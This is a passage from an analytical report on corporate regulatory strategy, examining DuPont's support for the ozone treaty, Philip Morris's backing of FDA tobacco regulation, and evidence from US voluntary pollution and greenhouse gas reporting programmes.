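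McFarland had been the only industry member of the scientific panel. Inside DuPont, the vice president for external affairs argued that if the company hesitated, its competitors would announce their own withdrawals first. He wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

### Why a ban could pay

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1988 it was selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, but that was only around 2% of its revenue. The two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned thin margins, and DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts.

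The substitutes looked like a better business than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell them for 5 to 10 times what CFCs sold for. Making them required difficult chemical engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer than half a dozen major producers were likely to share the market. At five times the price, DuPont could have lost four-fifths of its sales volume without losing any revenue. Its profits would have depended on production costs, which an expert team convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated at 3 to 5 times those of CFCs.

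Most customers could afford the increase. CFCs then cost between $1.30 and $1.75 per kilogram, so even a tenfold price rise would have added only about $12 to $16 to the cost of a refrigerator containing a kilogram. But customers had little reason to pay extra while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

This is a variation on raising rivals' costs, because the ozone treaty removed the old product from the market, which favoured companies that could make a replacement. Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

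DuPont also had good reasons to want the rule to apply worldwide. The aerosol ban had shown that American producers would lose sales to European ones if only the United States acted. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from US officials that the terms would not favour European producers. *Business and Global Climate Governance* (Falkner, 2009) argues that international firms are generally more likely than domestic ones to support common standards, if these give them a competitive advantage. Common standards save them the expense of following different rules in each country and raise costs for competitors in countries with weak rules.

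The treaty was also milder than the likely alternative. The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within a decade. DuPont officials preferred a compromise among many governments to a strict American law, so the company supported the treaty to forestall such a law. A company can forestall one law while inviting another when two governments or two levels of government might regulate it, although the economic models usually treat these as opposite strategies.

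### The suspected breakthrough

When DuPont announced its support for limits in 1986, European producers feared that it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. An AI company's rivals might similarly interpret a safety warning as a sign that the company has made progress. The European producers reluctantly accepted the case for limits, but only at levels that would allow production to keep growing.

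Parson told Grist that there was no breakthrough. He said DuPont and its competitors were working intensively on substitutes during the negotiations, but the crucial advances came from early 1988 onwards, after the treaty had given them a reason to spend the money. He traces the rumour to a 1993 article whose authors interviewed ICI executives and, in his view, repeated their claims uncritically. This appears to be an article by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. Maxwell's later article with Briscoe presents the breakthrough only as something the Europeans feared, and describes DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited.

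Some evidence suggests that DuPont was well prepared. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the treaty. The patents are better evidence of a head start than of a secret invention, because patents are public and DuPont had also published its findings on alternatives in 1980, so competitors could have learned a good deal about its early work. The head start was also fairly short, since in 1989 DuPont expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, several months before ICI.

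### What DuPont disclosed

DuPont cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait in the 1970s, but as a reason for limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe find that once the company had committed to a phase-out, it stopped emphasising the uncertainties and began to highlight the danger of delay.

DuPont's position changed unevenly. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In 1991 its executives took new measurements of Arctic ozone to the head of the EPA and urged a faster timetable. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995, earlier than the date DuPont had warned against. By then DuPont's commercial position had changed, because its substitutes were on the market or close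 to it. But the scientific evidence had also worsened, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

DuPont continued to express scepticism when doing so helped its products. Many of its first substitutes were HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs but still contain chlorine. When environmental groups proposed banning HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace CFCs in every use in the near term.

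Most of this was selective emphasis, since the evidence on ozone was largely public. Disclosure about the substitutes was selective in a more literal sense. In late 1987 and early 1988, the leading producers set up joint programmes to test the new chemicals for toxicity and environmental harm. Falkner points out that they cooperated only in this area, where they were not rivals, while competing fiercely over the products themselves. At the 1990 negotiations in London, developing countries wanted access to the technology, but governments rejected compulsory licensing, and this decision protected DuPont and other producers. The companies had good reason to share evidence that the substitutes were safe, because regulators and customers needed it, and to keep their manufacturing methods secret.

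### Did DuPont gain an advantage?

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont and the other major producers benefited substantially, but they give no profit figures for the substitutes. They also call the large producers joint winners, which is much stronger evidence that large producers gained an advantage over small ones than that DuPont beat ICI or Atochem by moving first.

DuPont did best in refrigeration and air conditioning, where equipment makers worked closely with the chemical industry and waited for it to supply new coolants. Elsewhere, many customers found they could do without its products. The electronics industry cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont planned to develop a direct replacement, but electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so the boards needed no cleaning.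 One environmental manager said that a ban was coming sooner or later and that the industry preferred "moving at our own pace". DuPont lost business because its customers had also prepared early for the ban. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. By 2017, only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues. The rest had changed to other technologies, contained the chemicals better or disappeared. The new market was far smaller than the old one, but the 15% is a share of uses, not sales, so DuPont could still have made good profits on a small volume, as it had planned.

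Within a month of the first treaty limits in July 1989, CFC prices had risen 30% with no increase in production costs, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter. Congress adopted a windfall profits tax to capture some of the extra revenue.

DuPont had helped bring in the original limits on CFCs, but it could not stop governments from restricting the substitutes too. It had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited them and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. The 1992 revision of the treaty added an international phase-out of HCFCs, although lobbying by American producers and users helped secure long exemptions. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well, because they are potent greenhouse gases.

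In 1989, the German producer Hoechst set an earlier phase-out date for CFCs than its competitors, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop making them. Falkner reports that Hoechst struggled to profit from its lead and remained a target of environmental campaigns for years. DuPont had also planned to stop in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioning.

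### Science, profit and the alternatives to a treaty

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the March 1988 decision. In 2007, DuPont testified to Congress that it had "voluntarily and unilaterally" committed to the phase-out, more than two years before governments agreed to one in London.

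The official's claim may well be true, but it doesn't settle much, because DuPont had understood the commercial implications since 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the 1988 decision only accelerated a change already under way. DuPont's managers also knew that the panel's findings would soon lead to stricter rules. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

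Another theory is that DuPont supported the ban because its patents on CFCs had expired. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, made a version of this argument in 1990. In a remark quoted by Greenpeace, he said companies supported the treaty because they could no longer protect CFCs with patents and wanted to sell more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. Expiry does not explain the timing well, since CFCs dated from the 1920s, but it helps explain why they had become a low-margin commodity, which is closer to Tolba's point.

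In Falkner's account, DuPont supported a phase-out because it judged that the science and the politics were moving in one direction and hoped to influence how governments carried it out. The 1988 findings did not prove that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer or dictate a particular policy, he argues, and DuPont could have continued to defend the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most industrial users of CFCs did. He accepts neither the purely scientific account nor the idea that the treaty was a commercial triumph.

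In Falkner's view, the industry never found a win-win solution. It fought regulation for over ten years, then lost an established business and had to pay for a new one. The treaty was a second-best outcome for the producers, who would have preferred to keep selling CFCs without restrictions. Maxwell and Briscoe's more favourable assessment makes most sense if the alternative was a strict American law that left European competitors free to sell CFCs, which was the outcome DuPont had most reason to fear by 1986.

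## Philip Morris and federal regulation of tobacco

The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, which President Obama signed on 22 June 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had publicly supported such a law for more than eight years. Its two largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. The law would let Philip Morris keep selling its existing product, whereas the rule DuPont supported would end sales of DuPont's old product and create a market for new ones.

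### From lawsuit to support

In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. In *Thank You for Regulating*, Barker dates Philip Morris's change of policy to February 2000, a month before it won the case.

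Philip Morris fell from second in Fortune magazine's ranking of admired American corporations in 1990 to 147th by 1997. In 1998 the four major tobacco manufacturers agreed to a $206 billion settlement with 46 states, and over 1998 and 1999 Philip Morris lost about $83 billion in stock market value.

The settlement also forced the manufacturers to release internal documents. McDaniel and Malone drew on about 3,000 of them in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and concluded that the company wanted regulation largely to repair its image. In March 2001 its head of corporate affairs, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate corporation again. He also argued that some law was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder one than any future Democratic Congress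 would.

A nationwide poll the company commissioned that month suggested the plan could work. When people learned that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, the share with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35%. In the same research, 63% agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. The company also ran 12 focus groups to test which explanation for its new position people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and Philip Morris made predictability one of its main public messages.

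*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) traces the strategy further back, to Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan begun in 1996 to restore Philip Morris's reputation, protect its political influence and keep its customers. The company also planned to befriend anti-smoking groups it considered moderate and isolate the rest. A 1998 legal white paper then described "reasonable" regulation, under which adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking, while the government would inform consumers and make sure that manufacturers added no further risks. Glantz and colleagues suggest that Philip Morris expected such a law to shift responsibility for warning smokers, and with it legal liability, to the government.

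These documents are far better evidence of motive than anything available on the supermarkets or DuPont. But most of the ones McDaniel and Malone used date from 2000 and 2001, and the researchers found none from 2004, when Philip Morris and the health groups first supported the same bill. By then executives also knew that outsiders might one day read what they wrote.

### Writing a "reasonable" law

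Philip Morris's law firm, Arnold & Porter, drafted model legislation, and the company gave members of Congress wording for their bills. (Anthropic, as discussed later, also drafted a federal AI bill that would govern it.) In 2001 Philip Morris favoured two bills, sponsored by Senator Bill Frist and Representative Tom Davis, but tried to hide the extent of its support. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had significant problems with the Davis bill and did not back it. Meanwhile, its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points and letters for Davis to use to promote it.

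A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that the rivals' opposition would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". In public, though, the company called those rivals obstructionists.

Both bills failed, and the major health groups had opposed the company's terms. By 2004 Philip Morris had given up several of its earlier demands, and that year it endorsed a stronger bill that the groups also supported. The bill passed the Senate but not the House, and became the basis of the 2009 Act.

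| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Let the FDA order a reduction, but not to zero |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population, including non-smokers |
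| Advertising aimed at adults | No new limits | Let the FDA restrict it as far as the constitution allows |
| State rules on advertising | Barred, as under a 1965 law | Mostly permitted |

McDaniel and Malone thought the company probably knew that the 2004 bill would fail, in which case it could support the bill and look responsible without being regulated. That explanation doesn't fit the following five years very well. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, spent $83 million on lobbying between 2003 and 2009, more than the rest of the industry combined, according to *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009), a Washington Examiner opinion column critical of the law. Some of that money presumably went to other issues, but the company still backed the bill when it was likely to pass.

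### What the market leader stood to gain

At the end of 2008, Philip Morris had 50.4% of the US cigarette market and Reynolds, its nearest competitor, had about 28%. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect public health law would have benefited Philip Morris, because a law that made it harder for any company to gain or lose customers would favor the one that already had half of them.

The Act exempts from FDA review cigarettes that were on sale on 15 February 2007, the day an earlier version of the bill was introduced in the House. Manufacturers of newer or modified products must get the agency's authorisation or show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. (Products launched between that date and March 2011 could stay on sale while the FDA considered the manufacturer's report.) Marlboro could therefore stay on the market without anyone showing that it met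 the new standard, while a new, less harmful competitor would have to go through review. Landman reported on the website PR Watch that Joel Nitzkin, of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" partly for this reason.

The exemption covered Reynolds's Camel and Lorillard's Newport as well as Marlboro. It protected every established manufacturer against newcomers, so it cannot by itself explain why Reynolds and Lorillard objected. They objected more to the advertising limits. Almost every smoker already knows Marlboro, while a smaller brand has to advertise to win customers away from it. The limits are similar to raising rivals' costs, except that they take away a way of competing instead of making each cigarette more expensive to produce.

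Barker doubts that the advertising limits fully explain the split in the industry, which he ends up calling a mystery. The 1998 settlement had already closed most outlets for cigarette advertising, and the constitution's protection of free speech restricts what further limits the FDA can impose. Less advertising would probably also shrink the whole market, so Philip Morris might gain a larger share of a smaller total. If advertising limits raised its share from 50% to 52% while total sales fell by 10%, the company would sell about 6% fewer cigarettes.

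The Washington Times (2009) reported that small manufacturers worried about the cost of compliance, which a company the size of Philip Morris could absorb more easily. Much of this cost would be fixed, and fixed costs tend to drive small firms out of the market. Congress tried to soften the effect by giving small manufacturers at least four more years to meet new manufacturing standards.

Other concessions helped the industry as a whole. The FDA cannot ban all cigarettes, require a prescription for them or raise the minimum age for buying them above 18. Before setting a product standard, it must consider whether companies can technically comply and whether the standard would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected both requirements to lead to years of lawsuits. Tobacco companies and growers also received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

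The Act banned cigarettes flavoured with fruit, spices or chocolate but exempted menthol, which was in about 70% of the cigarettes African Americans smoked. Critics often cited the exemption as a favour to the industry, but it would have been an odd way to help Philip Morris in particular, because Lorillard owned the leading menthol brand, Newport. The Act also let the FDA restrict menthol later.

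### Why the health groups accepted the bargain

According to the Congressional Record (2009), more than 1,000 health and faith groups supported the bill, including the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. They had good reason to, since smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year and the Supreme Court had ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco without a new law. Previous bills had failed, and the groups believed that none would pass without a compromise with the industry.

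The FDA could now order manufacturers to remove harmful ingredients, reduce nicotine and stop making unsupported claims about reduced risk. The Act brought into force the limits on marketing to children that the agency had tried to impose in 1996, and charged manufacturers a fee to pay for enforcement. It also required companies to submit all new documents on the health effects of their products and let the FDA demand their older research, so they could no longer choose which findings the regulator saw.

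Glantz and colleagues acknowledge many of these strengths, but they point to two earlier compromises that turned out badly. A 1965 law put health warnings on cigarette packs and stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising. Manufacturers later cited the warnings in court as proof that smokers knew the risks. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio, which also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry. Those messages had influenced consumers more than the advertisements had.

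They also argue that the groups settled for terms negotiated when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and could have asked for more after the 2008 election. They may be right, but a stronger bill might have lost Philip Morris's support, and nobody knows whether it would have passed without the company's backing.

### The racketeering judgment

While Philip Morris was asking for regulation, it was defending itself against a federal lawsuit that accused the major cigarette companies of running a fraud for half a century. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote mainly against organised crime. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment on 22 May, three weeks before Congress passed the tobacco bill.

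The fraud began in 1953, when the heads of five companies, including Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard, agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less dangerous than the others'. Unravelling depends on the firm with the best results disclosing them, and this agreement was meant to prevent that. For more than 40 years afterwards, the companies told the public that the link between smoking and disease was an open question, while their own staff treated it as a fact.

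The companies later promoted "light" and low-tar brands to smokers worried about their health. Their research had shown that people who switched to these brands inhaled more deeply, covered the ventilation holes or smoked more, and so took in as much tar as before. For a time, the companies understood this better than regulators did. The court also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents to protect themselves in lawsuits. Their conduct went well beyond selective disclosure, because many of their public statements were false. But the government failed to prove that they had deliberately held back safer designs.

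Philip Morris cited its support for FDA regulation as evidence that it had changed. Judge Kessler was not persuaded. She found that Philip Morris and six other defendants were likely to break the law again, partly because they were still making misleading statements during the trial. She made an exception for Liggett, a small manufacturer of discount cigarettes, which had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had helped the government's case against its competitors. Those admissions were a more credible signal than a call for regulation because they carried far more risk, exposing Liggett to lawsuits and to the anger of the rest of the industry.

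Philip Morris made smaller concessions. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that the company told a Senate committee in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", and promised to stop debating the point except in litigation. Its support for regulation did not extend to every regulator. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that it had used trade associations and other businesses to oppose a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients.

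After the 2009 Act passed, Philip Morris and other companies unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to review the racketeering judgment. They then argued that the Act had made the court's orders unnecessary because the FDA now supervised the companies. Judge Kessler rejected this argument in June 2011. If she had agreed, the law would have given Philip Morris some of the legal protection that seems to have been intended in the 1998 white paper. In 2017 the manufacturers were still disputing the wording of the corrective statements she had ordered them to publish, and they won a change to one passage, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017).

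### Did the advantage appear?

The rivals had predicted that the law would freeze market shares. Marlboro still leads, with 40.5% of US cigarette sales in 2025, according to Zacks' *Can Altria's Marlboro Brand Power Sustain Its Market Share?*. The 50.4% share in 2008 covered all of Philip Morris's brands, so the two figures are not comparable. But Marlboro lost 1.2 percentage points in 2025, partly because smokers were switching to cheaper brands. The law limits advertising and new products but leaves companies free to compete on price. Marlboro's lead is weak evidence that the law helped it, because the brand was already dominant in 2009.

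Altria still earned more than $11 billion from smokeable products in 2025, at an operating margin of 63.4%, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The company attributes this partly to higher prices. The barrier to new brands may have helped Altria sustain those price increases, but nicotine addiction also makes them easier to sustain, and the barrier protected the other established manufacturers too.

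The law did much less to protect cigarettes against other ways of taking nicotine. Altria says more than half of American nicotine users now choose smoke-free products, such as vaping devices and nicotine pouches. Many of the vaping products on sale are illegal because they lack FDA authorisation. Altria has to apply for authorisation for its own new products, and says it will limit its investment in vaping until the government does more about the illegal ones. Premarket review helped Philip Morris while customers wanted the products it already sold, but once customers wanted new ones, the review delayed Altria and every other company that obeyed the law.

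Smoking has fallen from about one American adult in five in 2009 to about one in ten, and cigarette sales fell by roughly 8% in 2025. Smoking was already declining before the Act, and taxes, smoke-free laws and vaping have all reduced it since, so it is hard to say how much the FDA has contributed. Philip Morris's reputation improved before the Act passed. In the company's own polling in January 2004, 41% of Americans agreed that it was more responsible than other tobacco companies, although it had also spent years advertising its charitable donations and programmes against youth smoking.

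## Voluntary pollution programmes in the United States

DuPont and Philip Morris were both market leaders with unusual products, so their histories are weak evidence of how ordinary firms behave. American pollution programmes provide a much larger sample. In the 1990s more than a thousand companies joined programmes that asked them to cut pollution further than the law required, while many more stayed out. Separate laws made both groups report their emissions or fuel use to the government, so economists could compare them without relying on figures the firms chose to publish.

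The comparison is still difficult because firms choose whether to join. A company that already plans to cut its pollution loses nothing by signing up, and its later improvement will make the programme look effective. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to correct for this.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also damaged the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

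The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the code did not require anyone outside the industry to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

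King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a database to which larger factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

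Dirtier firms, large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join. From 1990 to 1996, members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

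The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although the test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss the programme's main effect.

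Responsible Care may have worked against unravelling, the process in which firms with good results disclose them and so expose the rest. King and Lenox argue that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. A poor performer gains some of the good performers' reputation, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it took care.

The industry later tightened Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

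### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It invited 10,167 firms, and the 1,294 (13%) that accepted accounted for 59% of the releases in 1990. Each participant had to file a plan, and more than four-fifths of the plans included specific targets. Firms that missed their targets faced no penalty.

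Companies already had reason to worry about their reputations. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named major polluters. The firms featured prominently in it immediately approached the EPA and promised to improve.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 25% for other chemicals in the inventory. Participants cut their releases by 59% and non-participants by 43%. The EPA cited aggregate figures like these as signs of success. But the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that DuPont had supported, was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, and releases of the other 15 fell by 45%. Because the programme measured cuts from 1988, firms also got credit for cuts they had made before it existed.

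Three studies tried to isolate the programme's own effect, with very different results.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies joined for public recognition and to avoid possible liability and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. They also found that participation reduced releases, by less than 19% according to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. The main weakness of Khanna and Damon's study is that it did not allow for a general downward trend in emissions, so its estimate may include cuts that would have happened without the programme.

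In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007; Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna who worked with Damon) examined firms from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join the programme in 1991. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that a trend independent of the programme explained the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995. Their approach could understate the programme's effect if the EPA's campaign also influenced firms that declined to join, because that influence would look like part of the trend.

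Innes and Sam analysed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. After allowing for year-to-year changes, they found that participation reduced releases by more than 45% of the participants' 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of that effect came in 1992, soon after the firms had joined. This timing is a little suspicious, because redesigning a production process often takes more than a year and some firms may have started working on their cuts before joining. Innes and Sam corrected for this kind of self-selection, but the correction depends on how well they modelled firms' reasons for joining. However, participants had reduced their releases by only 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for non-participants, which doesn't suggest that they joined because they had already made their cuts.

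Later research, on balance, suggests a real effect. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect was weaker when the analysis used data on which firms had joined.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* tracked about 12,000 plants until 2013, although the programme ended in 1995. While it was running, participants did more than other plants both to avoid creating waste and to recycle or treat it. Afterwards they still did more recycling, recovery and treatment, and relied increasingly on treatment, but they no longer did more to reduce pollution at its source, the approach the EPA had particularly wanted firms to take.

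### Fewer inspections for firms that joined

The EPA said that participation in the 33/50 programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that firms that declined would face no extra scrutiny and firms that joined would get no relief. Innes and Sam tested whether inspectors treated firms this way.

Regulatory pressure encouraged firms to join. About half the firms in the sample took part. Firms that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and firms with more past inspections also joined more often.

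Innes and Sam compared how regulators treated 1,257 facilities. By 1995, participation had reduced a facility's chance of an inspection by 26% in one statistical model, and its number of inspections by 37% in another. The chance of an enforcement action was 44% lower. These estimates exclude any reduction in inspections that resulted from participants polluting less, so they suggest that regulators were more lenient with facilities simply for joining.

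The result depends on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, the average number of inspections per facility rose by almost exactly the same amount for participants and non-participants. Participants were much larger companies, averaging 34,000 employees compared with 5,000, and Innes and Sam argue that inspectors were paying more attention to large firms in those years. They reason that inspections of participants would have risen faster without the programme.

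The raw enforcement figures are more suggestive. The share of facilities that faced an enforcement action in a given year rose from 5.2% to 7.5% among participants and from 6.1% to 10.6% among non-participants, though the difference between those increases could be due to chance. Firms that joined after unusually frequent trouble with inspectors might also have had less of it over the next few years even without joining.

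If the leniency was real, it gave participants an advantage over rivals without any new law. An agency with too few inspectors may sensibly send them to companies that have promised nothing, so the leniency was not necessarily improper. The EPA later made such rewards explicit in a programme called Performance Track, whose members could report less often and get more flexible air permits.

Innes and Sam found no sign that firms joined to attract customers. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than other companies. Few customers could have rewarded participants, because even researchers had trouble finding out which firms had joined.

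### The greenhouse gas registry

In most cases of selective disclosure, outsiders never learn what a firm withheld. The US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry was an exception because power companies also had to file details of their fuel use with another federal agency. Researchers could calculate a company's emissions from the fuel data and compare them with the reductions it had chosen to report.

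Congress provided for the voluntary greenhouse gas registry in a 1992 energy law. The Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describes the original guidelines as "intentionally flexible" to encourage participation. They let participants report a single project and choose which gases to include. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had taken part.

Companies might also have benefited from reporting if Congress had later limited emissions. In 2002 President George W. Bush promised "transferable credits to companies that can show real emission reductions", which is close to what Alcoa wanted from a climate law. But the Department of Energy concluded in 2005 that it had no authority to award credits for early cuts, according to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), a submission from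 a free-market advocacy group. Any company that had reported reductions in the hope of getting credits was expecting a rule that was never adopted.

Kim and Lyon's *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011) found highly selective reporting. As a group, participating companies reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), an earlier version of the study covered 550 reports over eight years, and in 323 of them (59%) the company's emissions had increased. "The problem is not that companies are lying," Lyon said, but that they were taking advantage of loose rules.

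Suppose a power company emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It makes one plant more efficient, which saves half a million tonnes, but demand for electricity grows and the company's total emissions rise to 53 million. Under the original rules, it could report only the saving at that plant. It could also measure its progress against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what its emissions would otherwise have been. Each figure could be accurate and still mislead readers about whether the company's emissions were rising or falling.

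The main weakness of the comparison is that participants were often growing companies. Their emissions would probably have risen anyway, and the projects they reported may have made the increase smaller. Kim and Lyon partly address this by looking at carbon intensity, which measures emissions relative to output and so allows for growth. Joining the registry had no significant effect on carbon intensity, though some projects may still have been worthwhile.

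A document that the campaign group NRDC submitted to the US Senate shows that 100 power companies had reported emission reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999. But the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were by then 20% higher than in 1990.

Large firms under strong regulatory pressure were the most likely to join the registry, whereas pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to join. Kim and Lyon take this as a sign that the groups regarded the registry as greenwash. In the 33/50 programme, by contrast, firms were more likely to take part if they were in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. A plausible reason is that campaigners could check a 33/50 promise against the Toxic Release Inventory, while a registry report might describe only one favourable project.

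The Department of Energy revised the registry's rules in 2006 and began to require company-wide figures. In May 2025 it proposed to abolish the rules. Kim and Lyon's result led Vidovic and Khanna (2011) to expect that voluntary reports on other pollutants would be biased too, so they used mandatory emissions data when they returned to the 33/50 programme.

### Selective disclosure under scrutiny

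Power companies in one country may not be typical. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They defined selective disclosure as revealing relatively harmless environmental impacts in a way that hides a company's true performance. For example, a mining company might publish its office electricity use but not its toxic waste.

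Marquis and colleagues found that although more damaging companies have more to hide, they were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. A notorious polluter probably gains little from publishing a flattering statistic when journalists and campaigners already know about the rest of its record.

This fits Lyon and Maxwell's model of audits fairly well. But in that model, audits can also lead companies to publish less, which could itself explain a fall in selective disclosure, because a company that publishes nothing is not giving a flattering picture. The study's main weakness is that countries with more scrutiny differ in many other ways, including their laws, and the researchers could not assign scrutiny at random.

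Investors, as well as campaigners, may influence what companies disclose. Much earlier work assumed that companies with poor environmental records publicise good news and hide bad news, but some more recent research found otherwise. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied such companies in the United States and found support for an explanation based on financial materiality, or how much a piece of information matters to a company's finances.

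### Does voluntary action keep laws away?

The programmes provide some evidence that firms wanted to forestall regulation. Firms were more likely to join the 33/50 programme, and released less pollution, in states where Sierra Club membership was higher and a new law was presumably more likely. Innes and Sam estimate that 10% higher Sierra Club membership was associated with about 3% lower releases. But managers in those states may have cared more about the environment, or their neighbours may have complained more. Even if firms did want to prevent a law, these findings don't show that they succeeded.

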